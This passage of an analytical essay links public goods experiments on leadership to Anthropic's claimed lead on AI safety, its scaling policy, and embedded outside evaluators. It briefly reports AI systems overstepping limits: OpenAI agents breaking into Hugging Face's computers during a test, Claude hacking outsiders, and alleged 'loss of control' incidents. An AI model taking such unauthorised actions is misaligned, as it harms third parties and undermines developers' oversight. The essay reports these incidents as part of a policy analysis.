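About two-thirds of the 47 points come from the groups that kept the dilemma, where players cooperated much less if an elected leader had made that choice. Only 16 points come from greater cooperation after an elected leader changed the game, compared with zero for a leader chosen by lot. Those 16 points are the more natural sign of legitimacy, because low cooperation after a leader refuses the change could just as well be a reaction to bad news, as it is in a vacancy. Schories adjusts for what individual players wanted but not for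 what their leader wanted, so some groups in which the computer kept the dilemma had a leader who had asked for the change.

Even so, her result is hard to attribute to better leaders. Before the elections, the winners had cooperated in 2.5 of the first ten rounds, compared with 3.5 for the others. Afterwards, they cooperated no more than leaders chosen by lot. Players responded in much the same way whether or not their own candidate had won. These findings fit Rivas and Sutter's suggestion that people cooperate more when they have a say in how the group works, although here the players who had a say also made one more decision than those who did not.

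Views on the proper way to choose may vary between countries. Schories cites an experiment in China by Vollan and co-authors (2017), in which participants complied more with a rule the experimenters had imposed than with one the group had chosen. Vollan and co-authors attribute this to a culture of obedience to authority.

### Village authorities in Bolivia, China and Tajikistan

Leaders elected in a laboratory hold the role for about an hour among strangers. *Leadership and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Jack and Recalde, 2015) studied people who already held office, in 104 sessions across 52 rural Bolivian communities. Each community elects a president by majority vote. The post is unpaid, and many presidents find the work a burden. They generally don't seek the post but accept it when their neighbours choose them.

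The 580 participants earned 35 bolivianos for filling in a survey and could give any part of this to buy environmental education books for the local school. They earned another 10 bolivianos for attending the whole meeting, which brought the total to about a day's farm wage. In some sessions, everyone gave privately. In others, either the president or a randomly chosen participant first announced a donation, and everyone else then gave privately. This privacy kept presidents from finding out who had given little.

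Donations rose when the president donated first, but randomly chosen leaders had little effect. Presidents gave more when they led than when they donated privately, and their followers reacted more strongly. People were more likely to give a lot after a president gave a lot, and to give little after a president gave little.

Presidents might have known more about the books or the school. To test this, Jack and Recalde let half of the participants look at the books before donating. Those who had not seen them followed the president more closely, as we would expect if they inferred the books' quality from the president's donation. But those who had seen the books also moved their donations towards the president's, so information cannot be the whole explanation.

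The office itself may not explain the presidents' influence either. Presidents differed visibly from other residents, for example in education and wealth. When a random leader resembled a president in these ways, followers gave as much as they did under a real president. Much of the presidents' influence may therefore have come from status, which a wealthy or educated neighbour may have without holding office. Jack and Recalde describe this evidence as suggestive, partly because leaders chose their own donations, which makes it hard to separate the effect of who they were from the effect of how much they gave.

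Holding office made less difference in rural China. *Leading-by-example and the voluntary provision of public goods in rural areas* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared real village political leaders with randomly selected leaders in a public goods game with 550 residents. Political leaders raised average contributions by 1.43 yuan, about 22 per cent of what people gave without a leader, and random leaders raised them by 1.16 yuan, about 18 per cent. The difference of 0.27 yuan is not statistically significant.

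Villagers copied the political leaders less closely than they copied randomly chosen ones, the opposite of what we would expect if holding office made a leader's example more legitimate. Perhaps they saw a political leader's generosity as part of the job, and so as a poor guide to what an ordinary resident should give. Deference to officials might explain the result that Vollan and co-authors report, but it does not fit these villagers' behavior well.

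Müller (2020), in *Leadership in agricultural machinery circles*, tested the effect of letting members elect a leader in 19 existing circles of farmers in Tajikistan who shared machinery. Five members of each circle played 15 rounds. In each round, they could keep 20 somoni (about 3 US dollars) or put some of it towards a voucher for new equipment. Groups with an elected leader contributed 30 per cent more than groups without one.

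This figure includes the effect that any leader, elected or not, would have had by setting an example. In the experiments that Eisenkopf and Kölpin pooled, imposed leaders raised contributions by about a third without any election. Measuring what the vote added would require a comparison with leaders who got the role in another way, and 19 circles divided among several versions of the game are few for that.

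### Appointed leaders and volunteers

Yu and Kocher's experiment in Munich compared leaders drawn by lot with volunteers. Nobody voted, although the paper's introduction mentions voting. Overall contributions did not differ significantly between the two types of leader, but individual followers' responses are better evidence of acceptance. The table shows how much followers with a high (0.8) or low (0.4) marginal return added for each extra token the leader contributed.

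| Leader's return | Follower's return | Leader by lot | Volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| High | Low | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Low | Low | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Low | High | 0.50 | 0.34 |

In three of the four rows, followers responded slightly less to a volunteer. None of the differences is large relative to its uncertainty, so they are not evidence that people either resented volunteers or accepted them more. Sorting is an unlikely explanation, because Yu and Kocher adjust these estimates for how much each follower cared about others.

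Volunteers with the low return had the strongest claim to goodwill, since giving cost them the most. Yu and Kocher's regressions imply that they gave about 14.2 tokens, roughly twice the 6.9 that low-return leaders gave when the computer picked them. The volunteers' followers gave only about 1.3 tokens more on average than followers of the imposed leaders (9.9 versus 8.6).

Yu and Kocher suspect that followers chose whichever idea of fairness suited them. A low-return follower of a high-return leader could justify giving little by saying that members should end up with equal earnings. If the follower had the high return and the leader the low one, the follower could say that members should give equal amounts, and so avoid giving more than the others despite gaining more from the shared account. A volunteer who wants others to accept the example may first need them to agree on what a fair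 contribution is.

Voting on the type of leader does not necessarily solve this. Yu and Kocher describe a similar experiment by Ananyev (2019), in which players voted on whether the leader should have the high or low return. Most preferred a high-return leader, but leading by example did not raise cooperation either.

Leaders can be appointed for their competence rather than at random. Chemin (2021) found that leaders appointed this way did better than leaders who had selected themselves, which suggests that the most willing person is not always the best candidate. The finding does not show that people considered the appointment more legitimate, because competent leaders might have done better however they were chosen.

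Elections raise the same difficulty when voters know anything about the candidates. Matching elected and random leaders on education, earlier effort or quiz scores helps only if the experimenter has measured the qualities that matter. Adjusting for what leaders did removes from the estimate any benefit of election that works through their behaviour, and still misses differences that followers notice but the experimenter does not, such as how persuasive a message sounds.

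A cleaner test would hold an election in every group and keep the result secret. The computer would then randomly either install the winner or draw a leader by lot, and would tell the group which method it had used. The lottery would sometimes pick the election winner, so the experimenter could compare how followers respond to winners they know were elected and winners they believe were chosen by chance. If leaders also had to fix their contributions before learning how they had got the role, both the kind of person leading and the contribution would be the same in the two cases. In groups of four, the lottery would pick the winner only a quarter of the time, so the experiment would need many groups.

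### Why people may resent a generous member

Groups may reject even generous members. Parks and Stone (2010), in *The desire to expel unselfish members from the group*, set out to study tolerance of members who abuse a shared good, and found that participants also wanted to expel members who contributed a lot and used little of it.

Two further studies gave the same result and ruled out the explanation that participants saw the unselfish member as confused or unpredictable. A fourth study suggested two other reasons why participants wanted the person gone. Some thought the person set an undesirable standard for everyone else, and others saw the person as breaking the rules.

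According to Washington State University's account of the research, participants often complained that the unselfish person was "making me look bad". Someone who gives 5 tokens looks normal in a group where everyone gives 5, but stingy next to someone who gives 20. The complaint about rules would apply even if the comparison embarrassed nobody. People may feel that what members take should match what they give, and someone who gives a lot and takes little breaks that rule as much as someone who does the reverse. Participants occasionally suspected the unselfish person of ulterior motives, and rivals have made the same charge against an AI developer that claims to lead on safety.

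In some places, people even pay to punish high contributors. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same public goods game in 16 cities. Groups stayed together for ten rounds, with the same payoffs as in the four-player game in the first section. After seeing what each member had given, players could reduce one another's earnings by three tokens for every token they spent.

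In every city, players punished members who had contributed less than they did. Players in some cities, including Athens and Muscat, also often punished members who had contributed as much as they did or more, which was rare in others, such as Boston and Copenhagen. Cooperation was much lower where this second kind of punishment was common. When punishment was possible, average contributions ranged from about 6 tokens in Athens to 18 in Boston.

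A dislike of unequal earnings explains much of the punishment of free riders, but it cannot explain the punishment of generous members. If one member gives 20 tokens and the other three give 10 each, the generous member earns 20 and the others earn 30, so punishing the generous member widens the gap.

Low contributors who have lost tokens to punishment may punish high contributors in revenge, suspecting them even though they cannot see who punished them. Herrmann and colleagues also found more punishment of high contributors in societies with weaker norms of civic cooperation and less confidence in the rule of law. Where people do not regard tax evasion or fare dodging as seriously wrong, they may see punishment for free riding as unjustified and resent it. Others may dislike people who do more than their share, as in Parks and Stone's studies.

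Neither study tested people who volunteered to lead. Herrmann and his co-authors had everyone contribute at the same time, so no one set an example within a round. Parks and Stone asked about members who gave much and used little, whereas a leader in a linear public goods game benefits from the shared account as much as everyone else. The participants in that study also said they wanted to expel someone, which is easier than paying to do it.

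The results still matter for volunteers. Leading by example works by giving followers a standard to judge themselves against, and some of Parks and Stone's participants objected to that standard. An imposed leader who gives a lot sets the same standard but did not ask for the role. Followers who resent the comparison may therefore blame a volunteer more, or they may blame both equally because only the size of the contribution bothers them.

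An experimenter could test whether followers resent leaders for volunteering by letting followers pay to punish or exclude leaders, and comparing how they treat volunteers and leaders drawn by lot who have given the same amount. Low contributions alone would not show resentment, since free riders give little even when they like the leader. The leaders' reactions would also matter, because Parks said that unselfish people who are shut out of a group might give up or might try even harder.

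## Anthropic's self-appointed lead on AI safety and its rivals' responses

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, competes with OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, and nobody elected or appointed it to lead them on safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, left OpenAI at the end of 2020 with several colleagues because they felt its leaders were not taking the risks of AI seriously enough. He has since argued that Anthropic makes the whole industry safer by setting an example.

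Amodei calls this strategy a "race to the top". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes his explanation of it from an essay of 30 November 2026. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always "become much more interested" in the practice. Pressure from customers and the media sometimes works the same way.

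A follower who copies a generous leader in a public goods game gives up money, whereas a rival that cares nothing for safety may still copy Anthropic to protect its own business. Copying is therefore evidence of Anthropic's influence, but not of its legitimacy as a leader. Rivals should also be most likely to copy practices that recruits and customers notice. Mowshowitz worries that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic will praise whatever it does, which would give rivals a false idea of what attracts staff.

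Amodei adds that the strategy works much better for a company at the frontier, so Anthropic has to keep building some of the most capable models. Mowshowitz objects that this draws rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better safety practices. If he is right, Anthropic's leadership can harm the group as well as help it, whereas in a linear public goods game every token a leader contributes leaves the other players better off.

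### The first scaling policy

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to stricter security and release conditions as its models became more dangerous. The policy defined safety levels modelled on those that laboratories use for pathogens. A model would reach the third level if, for example, it could help an unskilled person do biological weapons work that would otherwise take a PhD in virology.

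Early in 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that Anthropic had been the first to commit to such a policy and that within a few months "the other companies all followed suit". He also said that rivals sometimes do something good first and Anthropic follows.

The dates fit his account for OpenAI, which published its Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic's policy. Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework after eight months, in May 2024. Meta and xAI followed after about 17 months, in February 2025.

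Governments had given the slower companies another reason to act. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. That deadline explains the timing of Meta's and xAI's frameworks better than Anthropic's example does. Google DeepMind published its framework only days before the Seoul summit.

The Seoul commitments resembled Anthropic's policy. Companies promised to define intolerable levels of risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below those levels. Anthropic may therefore have influenced the slower companies indirectly, by showing governments what they could ask for.

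Government pressure also predates the scaling policy. SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute* describes voluntary commitments on safety and transparency that seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, made to the White House in 2023. The commitments came in July, two months before Anthropic published its policy. In August 2024, the US government announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on the same day, so neither company was visibly following the other. The agreements gave the government's AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release.

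### Dropping the pledge to pause

In early versions of its policy, Anthropic promised to hold back models it could not make safe enough, whatever its competitors did. It dropped this promise in version 3.0, published in February 2026, saying that the world could end up "less safe" if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reads the new version as a commitment to put safety first only while Anthropic is ahead of its competitors. If competitors have strong safeguards, Anthropic plans to match them, but it will not delay if it tries and fails. The policy also separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it wants all developers to be required to do.

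In public goods game terms, Anthropic had promised to contribute regardless of what others gave, but it now behaves more like a conditional cooperator. A conditional cooperator who goes first normally risks giving more than the others. Anthropic has reduced that risk by making its contribution depend on what rivals do, but this also makes the contribution a weaker example to them.

Anthropic argues in its defence that a pause can harm everyone if less careful developers pull ahead. Whether this is right depends on how rivals would use the time. A pause would work as leadership by example if it prompted them to improve their own safeguards, but it might make things worse if it only gave them a chance to catch up.

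Mowshowitz writes that the revision broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He also objects that Anthropic replaced its fixed safety levels with a requirement to make a strong argument that a model is safe, and that Anthropic itself judges whether the argument is strong enough. He cites Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy, as saying that Anthropic's experiment in self-governance will have largely failed if Anthropic, even while ahead, doesn't follow the rules it recommends for everyone.

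Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, argues that the new version still serves the policy's original purposes, which were to force the company to work on safeguards, try out practices that others could adopt, and build agreement about the risks. Anthropic now also has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outsiders should therefore learn more about what the company is doing, even though it has promised less.

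How rivals interpreted the change is harder to establish than how critics did. Mowshowitz expects it to weaken commitments elsewhere. He sees some benefit in an offer to match competitors' safeguards, but thinks Anthropic put more pressure on competitors when it was prepared to adopt safeguards alone. However, rivals did not immediately copy every relaxation. OpenAI and Google still treated cyber operations as a core test after Anthropic dropped them from the dangers its policy covers.

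A promise to pause requires no sacrifice until a model becomes dangerous enough to trigger it, so it is closer to the non-binding pledges in Dannenberg's experiment than to an actual contribution. Those pledges had only small effects on what others gave. After Anthropic withdrew one such promise, rivals had less reason to rely on the next.

### The promise of embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing for slowing AI progress enough for safety work to catch up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he changed his position because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and because OpenAI's agents had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July.

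Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would give a permanent team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check whether the company followed its stated safety practices. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

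Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he agreed with Amodei and that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks, and pledged to give evaluators "employee-like access". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the proposal, but mentions a matching commitment only from Altman. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that all three endorsed the essay within 48 hours. Neither account lists Mark Zuckerberg of Meta among the supporters.

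Support for slowing down did not stop rivals from releasing new models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 frontier models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. By the end of that month, Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January and paused general releases of new frontier models. Google's releases are no sign that it had slowed down, but they do not directly contradict Hassabis, because Amodei had said that pacing did not mean halting progress.

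### What the evaluators got

Anthropic acted on its promise about a month later. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, it announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. It was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

The terms followed difficult negotiations. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA, says that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. SecureBio still needs Anthropic's approval to publish, but METR does not.

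OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Apollo Research studies whether AI models deceive their developers. The table compares the terms it accepted at OpenAI with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 6 | 6 |
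| Access | Office space, company hardware and about the same systems as Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected models and training data, monitoring systems and approved employees |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information that is infeasible or unsafe to share, or that is intellectual property |
| Publication | No veto over findings, but narrow redactions that METR can publicly question | Redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

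Apollo also can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying that if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

The other assessors have different terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how OpenAI tests its models for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will monitor training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote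 that this was less than METR had proposed.

Many safety researchers concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for outside investigators until it fired him, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports both criticisms and OpenAI's reply that no standards for such assessments existed yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

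Anthropic had gone further, though its programme has limits too. Global Security Mag quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expected the team to spend most of its time just keeping up with the documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was more enthusiastic and hoped this kind of access would become standard.

In November, METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times) and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR's statement that Anthropic's redactions covered some of the findings that mattered most to its conclusions about risk.

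Anthropic did not suppress the report's worrying conclusion, and Ajeya Cotra of METR said publicly that the company appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own scaling policy. But readers could not check some of the evidence behind METR's conclusions. After Amodei's second essay, Mowshowitz judged that neither company had provided full employee-like access, because each had intellectual property to protect.

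### Why OpenAI followed

Altman's pledge is the best evidence that Anthropic influenced a rival. He promised the same kind of access on the day Amodei's essay appeared, and that timing would be hard to explain if Anthropic had not influenced him.

But OpenAI had other reasons to let outsiders in, and had already done so. After the attack on Hugging Face, it allowed two METR employees and a researcher from another organisation to investigate. They spent six days on site in total, and METR published its findings in August, before Amodei's essay. OpenAI's staff were also pressing for caution. By late July, more than 1,100 people had signed a public statement by employees of AI developers on pacing the frontier. Almost half of them worked for Anthropic, and 330 worked for OpenAI, including its chief scientist.

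The evaluators themselves had been arguing for more access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (29 September 2026) points out that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

Government pressure grew during the autumn. In late September, leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI linked its November programme to this accord but, as Mowshowitz notes, did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. The programme's limited assessments also look closer to the accord's independent checks than to employee-like access. Anthropic, by contrast, cited both the accord and its own commitment when it announced METR's access.

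ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The lawsuit added to the pressures on OpenAI, but it probably came too late to cause the programme, since Transluce had announced its agreement on 13 November. OpenAI may have expected the suit, however.

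Anthropic's example therefore explains Altman's promises better than it explains OpenAI's actions. The summer's incidents had already forced OpenAI to accept outside investigators, and the terms of its November programme were closer to what it had promised the White House. Anthropic might also have influenced the accord, in which case the two explanations overlap.

### The charge of regulatory capture

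Some critics think Anthropic leads on safety for its own benefit. They accuse it of regulatory capture, in which a company or industry gets the government to write rules in its favour. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing this by spreading fear.

Critics made the charge again after Amodei's September essay. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Donald Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express finds an answer in the economist George Stigler's theory that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit, which would mean that companies asking for rules do not expect to be ruined by them.

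Smaller companies may have more to fear than established ones. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, argued that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and shut others out. He also objected that Amodei said a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. He called the plan "Skynet with a press office", after the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

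The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes a similar argument and questions whether the evaluators are independent. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine reports that some of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky co-founded. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, Dario Amodei's sister. The magazine also reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate.

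The word "cartel" is harsh, but competing companies that agree to limit their progress do restrict competition, and Amodei's second step would need an antitrust exemption. The claim that his rules would crush new companies is weaker. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed mandatory testing only for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Most start-ups would fall below that threshold, although those trying to compete at the frontier would not.

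Anthropic may gain from the rules it wants, as critics who allege regulatory capture say, but still want them because it sincerely believes they would prevent a disaster. Rivals may resist anyway, as followers in the market games did when a leader profited at their expense.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's reply

Safety advocates accuse Anthropic of not living up to its role. Mowshowitz reproduces a list by one of them, Nathan Calvin, who asked what kind of company Anthropic really was. Four of the nine items are about its efforts to advance AI faster: a team designing its own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up research, and the 26 per cent of AI development tasks that Claude "leads".

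Calvin also criticised Anthropic's revised scaling policy and its separate "frontier compliance framework". He said the framework was weaker and had no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses its models internally.

The last three concern its dealings with government. Anthropic told Congress that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later retracted that claim. After the White House accord, it said that "you can't do safety from second place". It also gave Congress a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law and, in Calvin's view, made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model.

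Amodei thanked Calvin for the scrutiny and conceded that Anthropic could have handled the last three matters better. He described the first four as ordinary business that predated his call to slow down, and defended the changes to the company's commitments as necessary for flexibility. He then listed things Anthropic had done for safety at a commercial cost, and said they "far outweigh" Calvin's list.

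Anthropic supported SB 53, a Californian law on AI transparency, when regulation was politically risky. It also offered its Mythos models only to selected partners from February until June 2026, while it strengthened safeguards against hacking. Amodei estimated that Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months as a result. He also said that its safeguards against biological weapons were strict enough to block some legitimate work by biologists.

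Much of this is reasonable evidence that Anthropic makes sacrifices for safety, although Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes had little choice. It is much weaker evidence that rivals follow. Amodei says some competitors advertise their more permissive handling of biology to win customers from Anthropic. He also says Anthropic was the first frontier company to stop selling to firms controlled from China and, as far as he knows, is still the only one.

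These examples suggest a limit to the race to the top. Publishing a safety framework is relatively cheap and may help a company recruit. But refusing customers gives rivals an opportunity to serve them, so rivals have a commercial incentive not to follow Anthropic's example.

### Duties that bind every developer

Rivals that reject Anthropic as a leader or consider it self-serving can ignore its example, but they still have to comply with the laws that apply to them. Amodei counts three state laws among the transparency measures Anthropic supported: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's audit law, SB 315.

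Amodei does not think setting an example is enough. In his September essay, he wrote that regulating all American frontier companies was the most effective way to slow the pace, because it would cover those unwilling to cooperate voluntarily. In November, he added that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

One weakness of legal duties is that companies can do the minimum. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 while keeping its scaling policy as a separate document. He takes this as a sign that a developer can submit one document to satisfy the law and follow another in practice. A company that sets a good example can also do more than any legislature would require.

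Anthropic currently does less by itself than it asks the law to require of everyone, which is also how a conditional cooperator would behave. Its own rule imposes a 14-day wait before a newly trained model that advances the frontier can help with research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to set a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long.

*As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) describes Amodei's legislative proposal as more detailed than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Some lawmakers still consider it too weak. Representative Greg Casar responded, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI.

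Federal duties of this kind may not come soon. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But Trump opposes binding regulation, and overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives.

### How the case differs from the experiments

In a linear public goods game, the direct cost of giving a token is the same whatever the followers do. But when Anthropic delays a model, its rivals gain time to catch up or pull ahead. Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. How much a leader loses by holding back therefore depends on what its rivals do, and they have a reason to exploit its restraint even if they value safety.

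The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-player race in which this temptation can decide the outcome. In one case, both players would prefer to pause, but each fears the other won't. In another, the leader pauses and the player behind speeds up. Anthropic's example could help in the first case by reassuring rivals, but would make matters worse in the second.

Followers in the laboratory also see exactly how much the leader has given, while AI developers see much less of one another's work. Amodei says that Anthropic delayed its first Claude model by about six months, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, partly because it did not want to start a race. Competitors could not see the delay at the time, so they could hardly have followed Anthropic's example.

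Outsiders still cannot observe much of the important activity at AI companies. Satellites can count missiles, as The New Indian Express notes, but they cannot show whether a data centre is training the next model or answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators could make restraint more visible and make it easier for companies to respond to one another's actual conduct, though redactions and restrictions on access reduce that benefit.

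There is also no imposed leader to compare with Anthropic, and nobody can observe how the years since 2023 would have gone with a different company leading, or with no leader.

Leaders in most of the experiments earned less than their followers, but Anthropic may earn more by leading, since a reputation for safety can attract staff, customers and investors. The company was preparing to go public in the autumn of 2026, at a valuation that The New Indian Express expected to exceed two trillion dollars. Amodei's list of sacrifices covers what Anthropic gave up by leading, but judging whether that was more than it could expect to get back would also require estimating what its reputation for safety is worth.
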